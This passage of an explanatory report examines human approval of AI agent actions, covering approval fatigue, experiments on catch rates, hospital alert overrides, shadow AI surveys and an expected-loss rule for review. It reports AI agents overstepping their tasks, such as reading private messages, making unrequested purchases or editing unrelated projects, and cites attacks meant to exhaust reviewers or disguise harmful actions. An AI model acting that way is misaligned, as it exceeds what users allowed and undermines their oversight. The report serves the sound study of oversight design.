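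Testers who had seen few prompts still allowed about 83% of the dangerous commands, which is arguably more worrying than the decline that followed. Fatigue that builds up during a session therefore explains only a small part of the misses. Many testers may have already been in the habit of approving prompts at work, and some may not have recognised the danger. A decline within one session also can't show whether attention recovers by the next morning or keeps falling over months.

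A typical employee's catch rate could well differ from 13.6%. Anthropic reported the result in an article announcing a product change that the result supports. The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command would not have harmed them, and people guarding their own files might look harder. On the other hand, knowing that they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the experiment compares catch rates but not false alarms.

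Anthropic's data from real use addresses part of the objection about stakes, because these users had real projects to lose. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But Anthropic did not randomly assign users to the two modes, so the groups may have been doing different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm. In an August 2026 blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval is unsafe, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

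### What an approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts. An earlier report put the figure at 93%. The company acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it thinks a rate this high suggests that many people click by reflex.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reviewer of mostly harmless requests would also approve most of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. One reviewer reads everything and refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless requests that she would rather handle differently. Another refuses 30 requests at random and on average catches 0.3 of the harmful ones. Both have an approval rate of 97%. In general:

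approval rate = 1 − (h × c) − ((1 − h) × f)

If 1% of requests are harmful and reviewers refuse a constant share of the harmless ones, raising the share of harmful requests they catch from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its approval rates because the company knew which command was dangerous.

Users reject 39% of plans, so they don't approve everything they're shown. But that rate doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans than other requests. A user may reject a safe plan because it takes the wrong approach, and there are probably more reasons to object to a plan than to a command that lists files. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agents, the users and the mix of requests may all have changed between the two reports.

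Hospitals have had the same problem for longer. Their prescribing software warns clinicians about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and clinicians override most of the warnings. A December 2025 review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, cites override rates of 49% to 96% for drug-interaction alerts, with a median of 87%. It also describes an academic medical centre where each admission produced 48 alerts on average. Reviewers later judged 92% of these alerts clinically insignificant, so even an attentive doctor would have overridden most of them.

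A 2026 review of nurses' digital workload, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, warns against assuming that an override means fatigue or inattention. The alert may duplicate an earlier one, arrive at the wrong moment or concern a known exception. A 2024 review, *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*, notes that doctors sometimes override a relevant alert because they already know about the risk or intended the drugs' combined effect. A retailer that counts refusals will have the same difficulty interpreting them. If an employee approves every refund for a month, the assistant may have made no mistakes or the employee may have missed them all.

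### Why reviewers stop looking

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about approval prompts. Respondents could choose several answers: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they probably overstate how careful they are. Their answers and the research on older warnings suggest that careless review has several causes, which can occur together but need different remedies.

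Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequences. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring". *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem through earlier security research. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people paid attention to, or understood, the permission screens they saw when installing phone apps. But Akhawe and Felt (2013) found, in a large field study of browser security warnings, that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

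Hospital research suggests a similar pattern with frequent alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, cites a study of UK hospital nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on nurses' own reports and compared different nurses at one point in time, so busier wards could explain some of the difference. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a January 2026 study, describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, causing clinicians to miss important alerts.

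Rare harmful requests would be hard to catch even if every prompt looked different. A reviewer who has seen 500 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and has had no practice at recognising a bad one. In Yan's experiment with ordinary computer users, 7 of 18 requests were overreach, and people who approved every action individually refused about 60% of the overreaching requests. In Anthropic's experiment, each tester saw one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 other prompts, and 13.6% of testers refused it. The lower refusal rate is consistent with rarity making harmful requests harder to catch, but the experiments also differed in their participants, tasks and prompts.

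An attacker can exploit both habituation and rarity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on anticipated attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

Under time pressure, reviewers sometimes skip reading even when they know they should read. An interviewee with three hours to deliver some code told Salerno and colleagues, "I'm not going to read anything." Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip an agent's reasoning or stop reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. In a February 2026 interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff similarly described dismissing alerts that appeared when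 they opened a patient's chart for some other purpose. A better-designed prompt is unlikely to help much if the reviewer's manager counts only finished work.

Trust is partly reasonable, because closely checking the next action of an agent that has been right a thousand times is usually a waste of effort. Of Salerno's respondents, 31.8% said they watch an agent less once it has proved reliable. But reliability at routine work is weak evidence of reliability at unusual work. Mitchell and colleagues also point to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They argue that people who stop doing a task gradually lose the skill they need to judge it.

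Reviewers give more attention to requests that seem risky. About three-quarters of Salerno's respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is an informal version of risk tiers, and it fails when a dangerous action looks routine, such as running a script with a harmless-sounding name.

### Fewer prompts without better decisions

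Yan's study suggests that if frequent prompts wear people out, sending fewer may not be enough to solve the problem. In August 2026, 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of travel, email and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport, and the other 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

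One group approved every action. Another saw only the 10 actions that an AI model had not allowed, which included all 7 cases of overreach. The third group wrote its own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. All other actions ran automatically.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review first | Users' own rules |
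|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, users' own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The time saved by writing rules was too small to distinguish from chance.

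The main reason is that people chose "ask" for most rules and then approved most of the overreach that came back to them as prompts. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. An "ask" rule doesn't block an action but prompts the person to decide later. Of the 245 overreach actions this group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 became prompts, and people approved 133 of them (66.8%). People without rules, who decided on each action individually, allowed only 40.3% of the same kinds of overreach. If the group with rules had been as strict at its prompts, it would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as the group without rules.

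Yan's data can't show why people with rules approved more. Having set some limits may have made them feel that whatever reached them was probably acceptable. Selection is another possible explanation, because the ten people who chose "never" for private information did not see those prompts and may have been the strictest reviewers. But selection can't easily explain the spending decisions, because 31 of the 35 people with rules still saw those prompts. They approved the lounge pass 61% of the time, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve every action.

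Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Someone shown a $12 travel insurance policy may decide to buy it, even though they never asked for it. Other approvals departed from what people had told Yan before the task, when asked whether an assistant should ever do similar things on its own. Where people had answered "never" but later set an "ask" rule, they approved 24 of 56 such actions. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so a company can't rely on users to notice when their rules protect them poorly.

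The experiment has limits. The day was simulated, nobody's money was at risk, and Yan recruited extra people for the group with rules after the original random assignment, although the first batch alone gave a similar result. Eighteen prompts in about eleven minutes is also far too few to show what happens to a programmer who sees hundreds. The result therefore doesn't refute approval fatigue, but it does count against the assumption that people who see fewer prompts will give each one more attention. The automated-review group also blocked no more overreach than the group that had to approve everything, even though only 3 of its 10 prompts were for required actions, compared with 11 of 18 in the other group.

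Organisations should therefore not count an "ask me first" setting as a safeguard until someone has checked how people answer the requests. Yan suggests showing users examples of the actions an "ask" rule will refer to them for approval, and helping them write narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known recipient. In this experiment, every action in the private-information category was unwanted, so a "never" rule would have blocked all the overreach there without stopping any required work.

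### Remedies for inattentive approval

The remedy with the most direct evidence is to show reviewers more of what they need to judge the action. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent puts raw invoice rows in a file with an ordinary name and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so a prompt that describes only the next step gives the reviewer no reason to refuse.

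Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided them among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
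| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Organising it around the consequence (for example, stating that the attachment came from raw invoice rows) may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. People also refused harmless requests slightly more often as the screens became more detailed. With only 20 people per screen and half the requests unsafe, the exact rates won't apply to ordinary work.

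Detailed prompts take longer to review. At 33 seconds each, the retailer's eight daily approvals would take under five minutes, but two hundred would take nearly two hours, and few people would keep reading that long. Detailed prompts therefore make the most sense after an organisation has reduced the number of approval requests. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts state whether and how the action can be undone, which would let reviewers spend less time on reversible actions.

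Evidence from hospitals gives some support for removing low-value prompts. The medical centre with 48 alerts per admission withdrew and redesigned its system, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them. However, greater acceptance does not necessarily mean fewer injured patients, and doctors disagree about which alerts are safe to remove.

Some designers propose software that learns from past decisions which prompts it can drop. One hospital project predicted with 91 to 96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override. But doctors may override some alerts that matter, so predicting an override doesn't show that the alert is safe to drop. Salerno and colleagues raise the same objection for AI agents, since users may keep approving requests because they are tired or facing a deadline. Yan's version is safer because the software only suggests a rule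 and the user has to confirm it, though a tired user may confirm the rule too.

Another approach is to make reviewers think before they can approve a request. Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, which should prevent anchoring and leaves a record for later audits. At high-stakes moments, the software would also prompt reviewers to explain their reasons, with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They do not test these proposals on people who supervise agents.

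Evidence from neighbouring fields is mixed. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that forcing people to think first can reduce over-reliance on AI advice, but Mitchell and colleagues note early signs that users dislike such systems. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings about AI systems that steer people towards poor choices, such as a worse and more expensive hotel. People followed the steering 71.7% of the time without a warning and 53.7% with a warning at the moment of choice. When the warning also forced them to think, the rate was 63.0%, not statistically distinguishable from either of the others. In hospitals, only single-site studies have shown that requiring a written reason for overriding serious alerts is workable.

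A plain interruption at the right moment may therefore work as well as a compulsory question. *Are You Sure?* (2026), which tested how easily 303 people fell for deception through AI agents, similarly recommends warnings that interrupt the user and make checking easy. Reviewers may also start answering compulsory questions out of habit, since someone who must type a reason 50 times a day can paste "looks fine" each time.

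Mitchell and colleagues also suggest reviewing related actions in one batch, enforcing breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks and ending productivity targets that reward quick approval. Breaks and rotation address tiredness but might achieve little alone. Based on Anthropic's figures, a break that fully restored a tester's attention would only return the catch rate to about 17%. Changing the targets addresses time pressure, which breaks and better screens cannot remove.

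For the retailer, a stated reason would be most useful on the two daily changes to account details. The approver could record how the customer proved their identity, which is a specific question that takes a few seconds to answer, and someone else can check the answer later.

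## When users go around the controls

Users who are tired of approval prompts can avoid them by granting a very broad standing permission, turning off every prompt, or switching to an AI tool their employer has not approved. These workarounds often remove useful controls along with pointless ones. For example, the setting an employee uses to turn off prompts for order look-ups may also turn off prompts for refunds.

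People who favour lighter controls often claim that heavy control of low-risk work causes users to bypass controls. To test this, researchers would have to vary the effort a control takes, keep the risk of the work the same, and count how many people bypass the control. Most available evidence shows only how many people bypass controls and what reasons they give.

### Loosening controls inside the tool

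The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. About 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had permissions so broad that Anthropic considers them nearly equivalent. If both numbers are shares of all active users, as the wording suggests, almost everyone who wrote a standing permission wrote a very broad one. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

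At least once, 62% of users had worked in the mode without prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. The 62% probably overstates how many people stopped using prompts, because it includes anyone who once silenced requests for a single harmless command. The 25% is a better guide to unsupervised work, but it is a share of sessions, not users, so someone who opens twenty a day counts twenty times as much as someone who opens one.

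These figures don't show what each user had at stake. A session without prompts is much more dangerous on a company's live systems than in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach.

An independent count is lower than the figure for Anthropic's active users. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) examined 2,660 agent setups and found that 15.4% had either broad advance approval to run commands or a separate weakness, a software package with no fixed version. At most 15.4% therefore had broad approval. The two results don't contradict each other because they cover different populations.

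The products themselves encourage users to loosen controls broadly. Wang and colleagues describe options that always allow a kind of request, grant permission for a whole session, or skip all approvals. They conclude that every option commercial products offer for reducing prompts requires either trusting the agent with more or relying on a correctly configured sandbox. A user who only wants fewer prompts for harmless requests may therefore choose a setting that also allows dangerous ones.

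Users loosen controls more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed people who signed up for Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users with around ten sessions.

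Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action and experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but more interruptions don't necessarily mean that experienced users catch more harmful actions. Someone who has turned off prompts can't use them to refuse an action, so interrupting is one of the few ways left to object. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An interruption may also come too late if the agent has already deleted a file or sent an email.

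Developers gave similar reasons in another survey, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Of 203 developers who use AI coding agents, 65% stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

### Why practitioners loosen the controls

The reasons software practitioners gave Salerno and colleagues for going around controls include fatigue and the volume of requests. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all, and another sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

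Other practitioners loosened controls because they judged the risk low. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a controlled environment. In the survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in an isolated environment, and 57.0% said they were more likely to if they trusted the tool or its vendor. Some people gave blanket approval but kept passwords, certain commands or sensitive code off limits, arguably creating their own risk tiers. By contrast, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

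These judgements can be wrong. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that full permission sometimes led the agent to create extra files. A third found individual permission messages easy to understand, but after bypassing them was no longer sure what the agent was doing. Users who have turned prompts off may therefore have little information to help them reconsider that decision.

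Wu and colleagues found little sign that developers doing dangerous work are stricter, as they should be if people loosened controls mainly because the work was low-risk. Their survey measured how often developers approved actions without close review. Such inattentive approval is not a workaround, but the two probably share some causes. In the survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action this way. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, so the type of action made some difference. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

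Developers who knew about the dangers tended to review agents' work less closely. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve freely see more go wrong.

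The survey also suggests that personal habits affect how much independence developers give agents. Developers rated this independence in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and security work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%. Most of the variation was unexplained, and some of it may reflect individual developers treating particular activities differently. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and the researchers discarded 251 suspiciously fast responses, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

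### How common unapproved AI use is

Employees can also leave the organisation's tools altogether and work with AI tools their employer has not approved. This practice, often called shadow AI, takes the work outside the employer's logs, edit limits and approvals. In recent surveys, the share of people who do something like this ranges from about a fifth to nearly nine in ten.

Most of the sponsors sell products or advice related to the problem. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for managing IT operations. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) covers a survey by the security company BlackFog. The figures in Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* come from TrustedTech, which sells Microsoft licences and support. Those in Boston 25 News' *79%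 of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI* come from the automation company Zapier, and those in HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* come from the computer maker Lenovo.

The advisory firms Gartner and Deloitte also ran surveys. Gartner's results appear in Dynamic Business' *Turns out employees do not trust the AI tools their companies picked*, and Deloitte's appear in ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work that they're paying*. Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to professionals, published its own survey. Microsoft's UK figures come second-hand from TechRadar's *What employee adoption of Shadow AI is telling the enterprise*, an opinion piece by an executive at an AI vendor. A survey's sponsor usually chooses the questions and which answers to publicise, though a commercial interest doesn't make a figure wrong.

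| Sponsor | Reported by | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Dynamic Business | 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries | Using personal AI tools for work tasks | 88% of those with employer-provided AI |
| Microsoft | TechRadar | UK employees | Having used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| PagerDuty | Janke | 1,250 office staff outside IT, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | Having used AI they believed company policy did not permit | 66% |
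| TrustedTech | Help Net Security | US and UK workers | Using unapproved AI tools | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of others |
| Zapier | Boston 25 News | 1,005 US workers at companies with 500 or more staff | Having ignored their workplace's AI restrictions | 50% |
| BlackFog | IT Brief New Zealand | 2,000 UK and US employees | Using AI tools their employer had not approved | 49% |
| Thomson Reuters | Thomson Reuters | Professionals across industries | Using AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned | 34%, and about 27% in government |
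| Deloitte | ITPro | UK workers | Using generative AI without their employer's knowledge | 31% |
| Lenovo | HRD | 6,000 full-time staff at organisations with 1,000 or more workers | Using AI outside the IT department's oversight | A fifth to a third |

Much of the difference between the surveys' figures comes from wording. PagerDuty asked about AI use that people believed their employer prohibited. Gartner counted personal tools, which some employers allow. Deloitte's respondents used AI without their employer's knowledge, but the employer might have allowed it. BlackFog's "not approved" could include people whose employer has no AI policy.

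The surveys' percentages also apply to different groups. TechRadar's *I've just done about 2 weeks' work in an hour* reports that Deloitte surveyed 25,000 UK workers and that the 31% is a share of those who use generative AI. Since 63% of workers had used it for work, the share of all workers is about 20% (0.63 × 0.31). Janke describes PagerDuty's 66% once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI. Gartner's 88% excludes everyone whose employer provides no AI.

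Some figures measure the share of companies rather than the share of employees. In August 2025, Fortune reported on a study that found employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. If three in ten employees at every company did so, the result would be 100% of companies but only 30% of employees.

Survey figures also depend on who answers. Judging by TrustedTech's result, a sample with many managers would give a higher figure than one with few. PagerDuty's rate was 72% at organisations with at least 1,500 employees and 60% at smaller ones, according to TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*.

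A larger 2025 survey of 48,000 people worldwide, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), found that 44% had used AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. That could include giving confidential data to an approved tool. Together, the surveys show that unapproved use is common among office workers, but not whether it involves a third of them or two-thirds.

### Missing tools, poor tools and unclear rules

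Many people use unapproved AI for reasons other than avoiding heavy controls, such as having no approved tool. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said their employer provided no AI tools, and in Microsoft's, more than a quarter of UK employees gave the lack of an approved alternative as a reason. Removing approval steps would not help people who have no approved tool.

Others have an approved tool but prefer another. When Zapier asked people why they used personal AI accounts for work, 53% said they preferred their own tool's interface or experience, and 33% said their employer's tools didn't fit their needs. Habit plays a part, since 41% in Microsoft's survey were using tools they already used in their personal lives. Gartner found that employees often used personal tools to save time. Those who used both personal and employer tools were 1.7 times as likely to report saving significant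 time as those who used only their employer's. In PagerDuty's survey, 44% had used AI to get around the limits of approved software. Some of those limits may have been security controls, and others missing features.

People can also break a rule without knowing it. TrustedTech found that 14% of employees used AI tools at work without knowing whether their employer had approved them. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, 41 of 65 respondents were not aware of any AI policy and another 18 were unclear about the details. The other six said they knew the policy and followed it. The study did not establish whether a policy existed or whether anyone broke it. Still, employees who don't know about a rule can't be bypassing it because it is burdensome.

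In Zapier's survey, 39% of personal-account users said it was too difficult or slow to get an employer-provided tool, which is the closest thing to a complaint about heavy controls. Respondents could evidently choose several reasons, so some of these people also preferred their own tool. Their complaint is also about getting access to a tool, whereas approval prompts control what the tool does afterwards. It may reflect a slow purchasing department more than the review of AI actions.

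*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom secretly used generative AI at companies that banned it entirely. One explained that without it, reading a colleague's chat message during a meeting meant pressing a series of buttons while everyone waited. These participants had an unusually strong need for the tool, and a small group of interviews can't separate the effect of that need from the effect of such a heavy control.

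Rates of unapproved use are hard to compare between organisations because their rules differ. A company with strict rules will record more violations even if its staff behave like everyone else's. This could explain some of the difference PagerDuty found between large and small organisations. Similarly, if an employer approves a popular chatbot, the rate of unapproved use there will fall immediately without anyone changing what they do.

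### Barcodes and the compliance budget

Researchers have seen people bypass workplace controls that don't involve AI. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five hospitals where nurses scan a patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a dose, so that software can confirm the match. They shadowed nurses at two hospitals, interviewed staff at all five and analysed records of overridden alerts. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications.

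The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Many causes were practical obstacles rather than impatience. Barcodes on medicines were torn, smudged or missing, wristbands were wet or chewed, scanner batteries died, and wireless connections failed. Emergencies also left no time to scan. In such cases, the nurse had to choose between following the procedure and giving the patient the medicine on time.

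These workarounds happened during high-risk work, where a mismatch could mean giving someone the wrong drug. People therefore bypass controls even when the stakes are high. The AI equivalent of a torn barcode might be an approval prompt that goes to someone on holiday, or a sandbox that blocks a program the task needs, and reducing the number of prompts would not fix either problem.

Van der Veen and colleagues (2018), in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, observed nurses giving 5,793 doses in Dutch hospitals. The nurses used a workaround for about 63% of the doses, and the odds of a medication error were roughly three times as high when they did. The workarounds may not have caused all the extra errors, because pressure on a busy ward could contribute to both. The 63% is much higher than the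 override rates in the 2008 study, partly because the observers also counted workarounds other than alert overrides. An organisation that looks only at its logs may therefore underestimate how often people avoid a control.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) proposed a general explanation in *The Compliance Budget*. They interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. In their account, employees weigh the effort of each rule against its benefits to themselves and the organisation. The effort adds up across rules, and once it reaches the limit of what an employee will put up with, they are much less likely to comply with anything that gets in the way of their work.

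If the account is right, a control on low-risk work also weakens controls on other work. If a retailer makes employees approve every order look-up and every correction to an internal note, they may run out of patience and look for a way around refund approvals too, even if they consider those sensible. This possible effect is the best theoretical reason for removing needless prompts.

The evidence for the budget is thin, however. Seventeen interviews can suggest that such a limit exists but can't measure it, and the researchers did not add or remove rules to see whether compliance with the others changed. The reasoning also risks being circular, because any broken rule can be explained by saying that the person's budget had run out, and nobody can disprove this without a separate measure of the budget.

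Later interviews revealed a third response to security rules, besides complying and giving up. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed 118 interviews at a multinational company. They found employees who cared about security but thought they could not get their work done if they followed the official rule, so they devised their own protection. The practitioners who gave agents blanket approval but kept passwords off limits seem to have done something similar. These arrangements may be sensible, but the security team can't check them if it doesn't know about them.

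### Does heavy control cause the bypassing?

Burdensome controls clearly cause some workarounds. For example, a nurse may record a dose another way because a torn barcode won't scan. Practitioners also say they bypass prompts because there are too many, but this is weaker evidence, since people don't always know why they do things and may prefer an excuse that blames the software. Still, observation in hospitals and interviews in several industries support the same conclusion.

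It is much less certain that loosening controls on low-risk AI work would noticeably reduce bypassing. The evidence from permission settings, the autonomy study and the surveys is all correlational or self-reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes the cases where users let everything run to hundreds of prompts per session, but it relies on a collection of problem reports, with no comparison group of users who received fewer prompts.

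Yan's experiment comes closest to varying the burden while holding risk fixed. All participants supervised the same actions, but some groups got fewer prompts. Participants couldn't switch prompts off during the simulated day, so the experiment couldn't measure bypassing. Only those who wrote rules beforehand could avoid prompts, and 16 of these 35 people chose to be asked in all four categories. This suggests that new users don't start out wanting to escape prompts, although these participants hadn't spent a month answering them.

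Growing trust explains the increase in automatic approval with experience about as well as fatigue does. By the 750th session, a Claude Code user has answered many prompts and has also seen the agent do a lot of work successfully. Anthropic describes the increase as a steady accumulation of trust. It adds that the default setting required approval for each action, so some users may have been adjusting the product to suit their preferences as they got to know it. People who dislike the agent may also stop using it long before session 750, so the remaining users would be more trusting.

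If fatigue is the main reason people turn prompts off, those who receive fewer low-risk prompts should do so less often, and some who had turned them off should accept them again. If trust is the main reason, reducing prompts should change little, and people should become stricter after the agent makes a serious mistake. One of Salerno's interviewees did become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But in Wu's survey, people who knew of incidents were less careful, so neither explanation accounts for all of the evidence.

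Product changes make it possible to compare these predictions. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that letting commands run automatically inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Comparing how many similar users switched prompts off with and without the sandbox would be more informative than another survey of fatigue. Anthropic also says that the software company Gusto adopted the automated check to end permission fatigue that was pushing engineers to bypass checks entirely. Anthropic gives no bypass rates from before and after the change, so the example shows what Gusto believed was causing the bypassing but not whether the automated check reduced it.

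Some users would almost certainly still bypass light controls. Everyone in Gartner's 88% had an AI tool from their employer. In Zapier's survey, 35% of people who used personal accounts for work said they used AI too rarely to need a work account. Nearly a third of employees told TrustedTech they would keep using AI even if their workplace banned it and they could face discipline. That answer is hypothetical, but it suggests that some people decide for themselves whether to use AI.

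The high rate among decision-makers is also hard to explain by burden alone, because senior staff often have more influence over the rules and easier access to tools. Help Net Security reports that they were more likely than other employees to believe their organisation monitored AI use, and suggests that some avoid approved tools so that their activity can't be traced to them. Logging could therefore lead some people to avoid approved tools, even though it never interrupts their work.

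Letting order look-ups run without approval would save the retailer's employees 50 prompts a day on low-risk actions, which is worth doing whatever the cause of bypassing. The uncertainty about the cause matters more for refunds. Employees who receive fewer prompts might still switch off the remaining ones, so a setting they can change for look-ups should not affect refund approvals.

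## Working out how much human review to require and where

Locking the refund approvals so that employees can't switch them off is worthwhile only if the approvals prevent more loss than they cost. An organisation can estimate whether they do from four numbers: the chance that an action is harmful (p), the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches (d), the loss when a harmful action goes ahead (L) and the cost of one review (c).

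### The expected-loss rule

Without review, the average loss per action is p × L. With review, a harmful action goes ahead only if the reviewer misses it, so the average loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the organisation also pays c each time. Review therefore pays when:

p × d × L > c

Suppose the retailer uses the same assistant on its American site. There, 2% of actions of every type are harmful, employees catch half of the harmful ones, and each review costs $1 in staff time.

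| Action | Loss if harmful | Average loss a review prevents | Gain after the $1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to an internal note | $5 | $0.05 | −$0.95 |
| Refund | $200 | $2 | $1 |
| Change to account details | $5,000 | $50 | $49 |

With these numbers, review is worth its cost for any action that could lose more than $100. Reviewing note edits at a dollar each would be worthwhile only if the assistant got at least 40% of them wrong.

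The account changes are worth reviewing under almost any plausible assumption, but reviewing the refunds is worth the cost only if employees catch more than a quarter of the bad ones. If they caught 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment, each refund review would prevent about $0.54 of loss and cost $1. Showing the approver the order and the payment history could therefore matter more than adding another approval step.

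The retailer will have to measure p and d for itself. In a letter to The Business Times, Pan calls for evidence on where human intervention catches material problems, where it changes the proposed action and where it only adds delay.

### What a review costs

One dollar may be too low. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) is the source of the estimate Pan quoted, that oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. Oversight is expensive partly because risk experts and other specialists often do it.

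The estimate leaves out each agent's fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. It also comes from a consultancy's experience with its clients, and it doesn't show whether the oversight was worth the money. A bank could spend 75% of its variable costs on review and still save money if the reviews prevented large enough losses.

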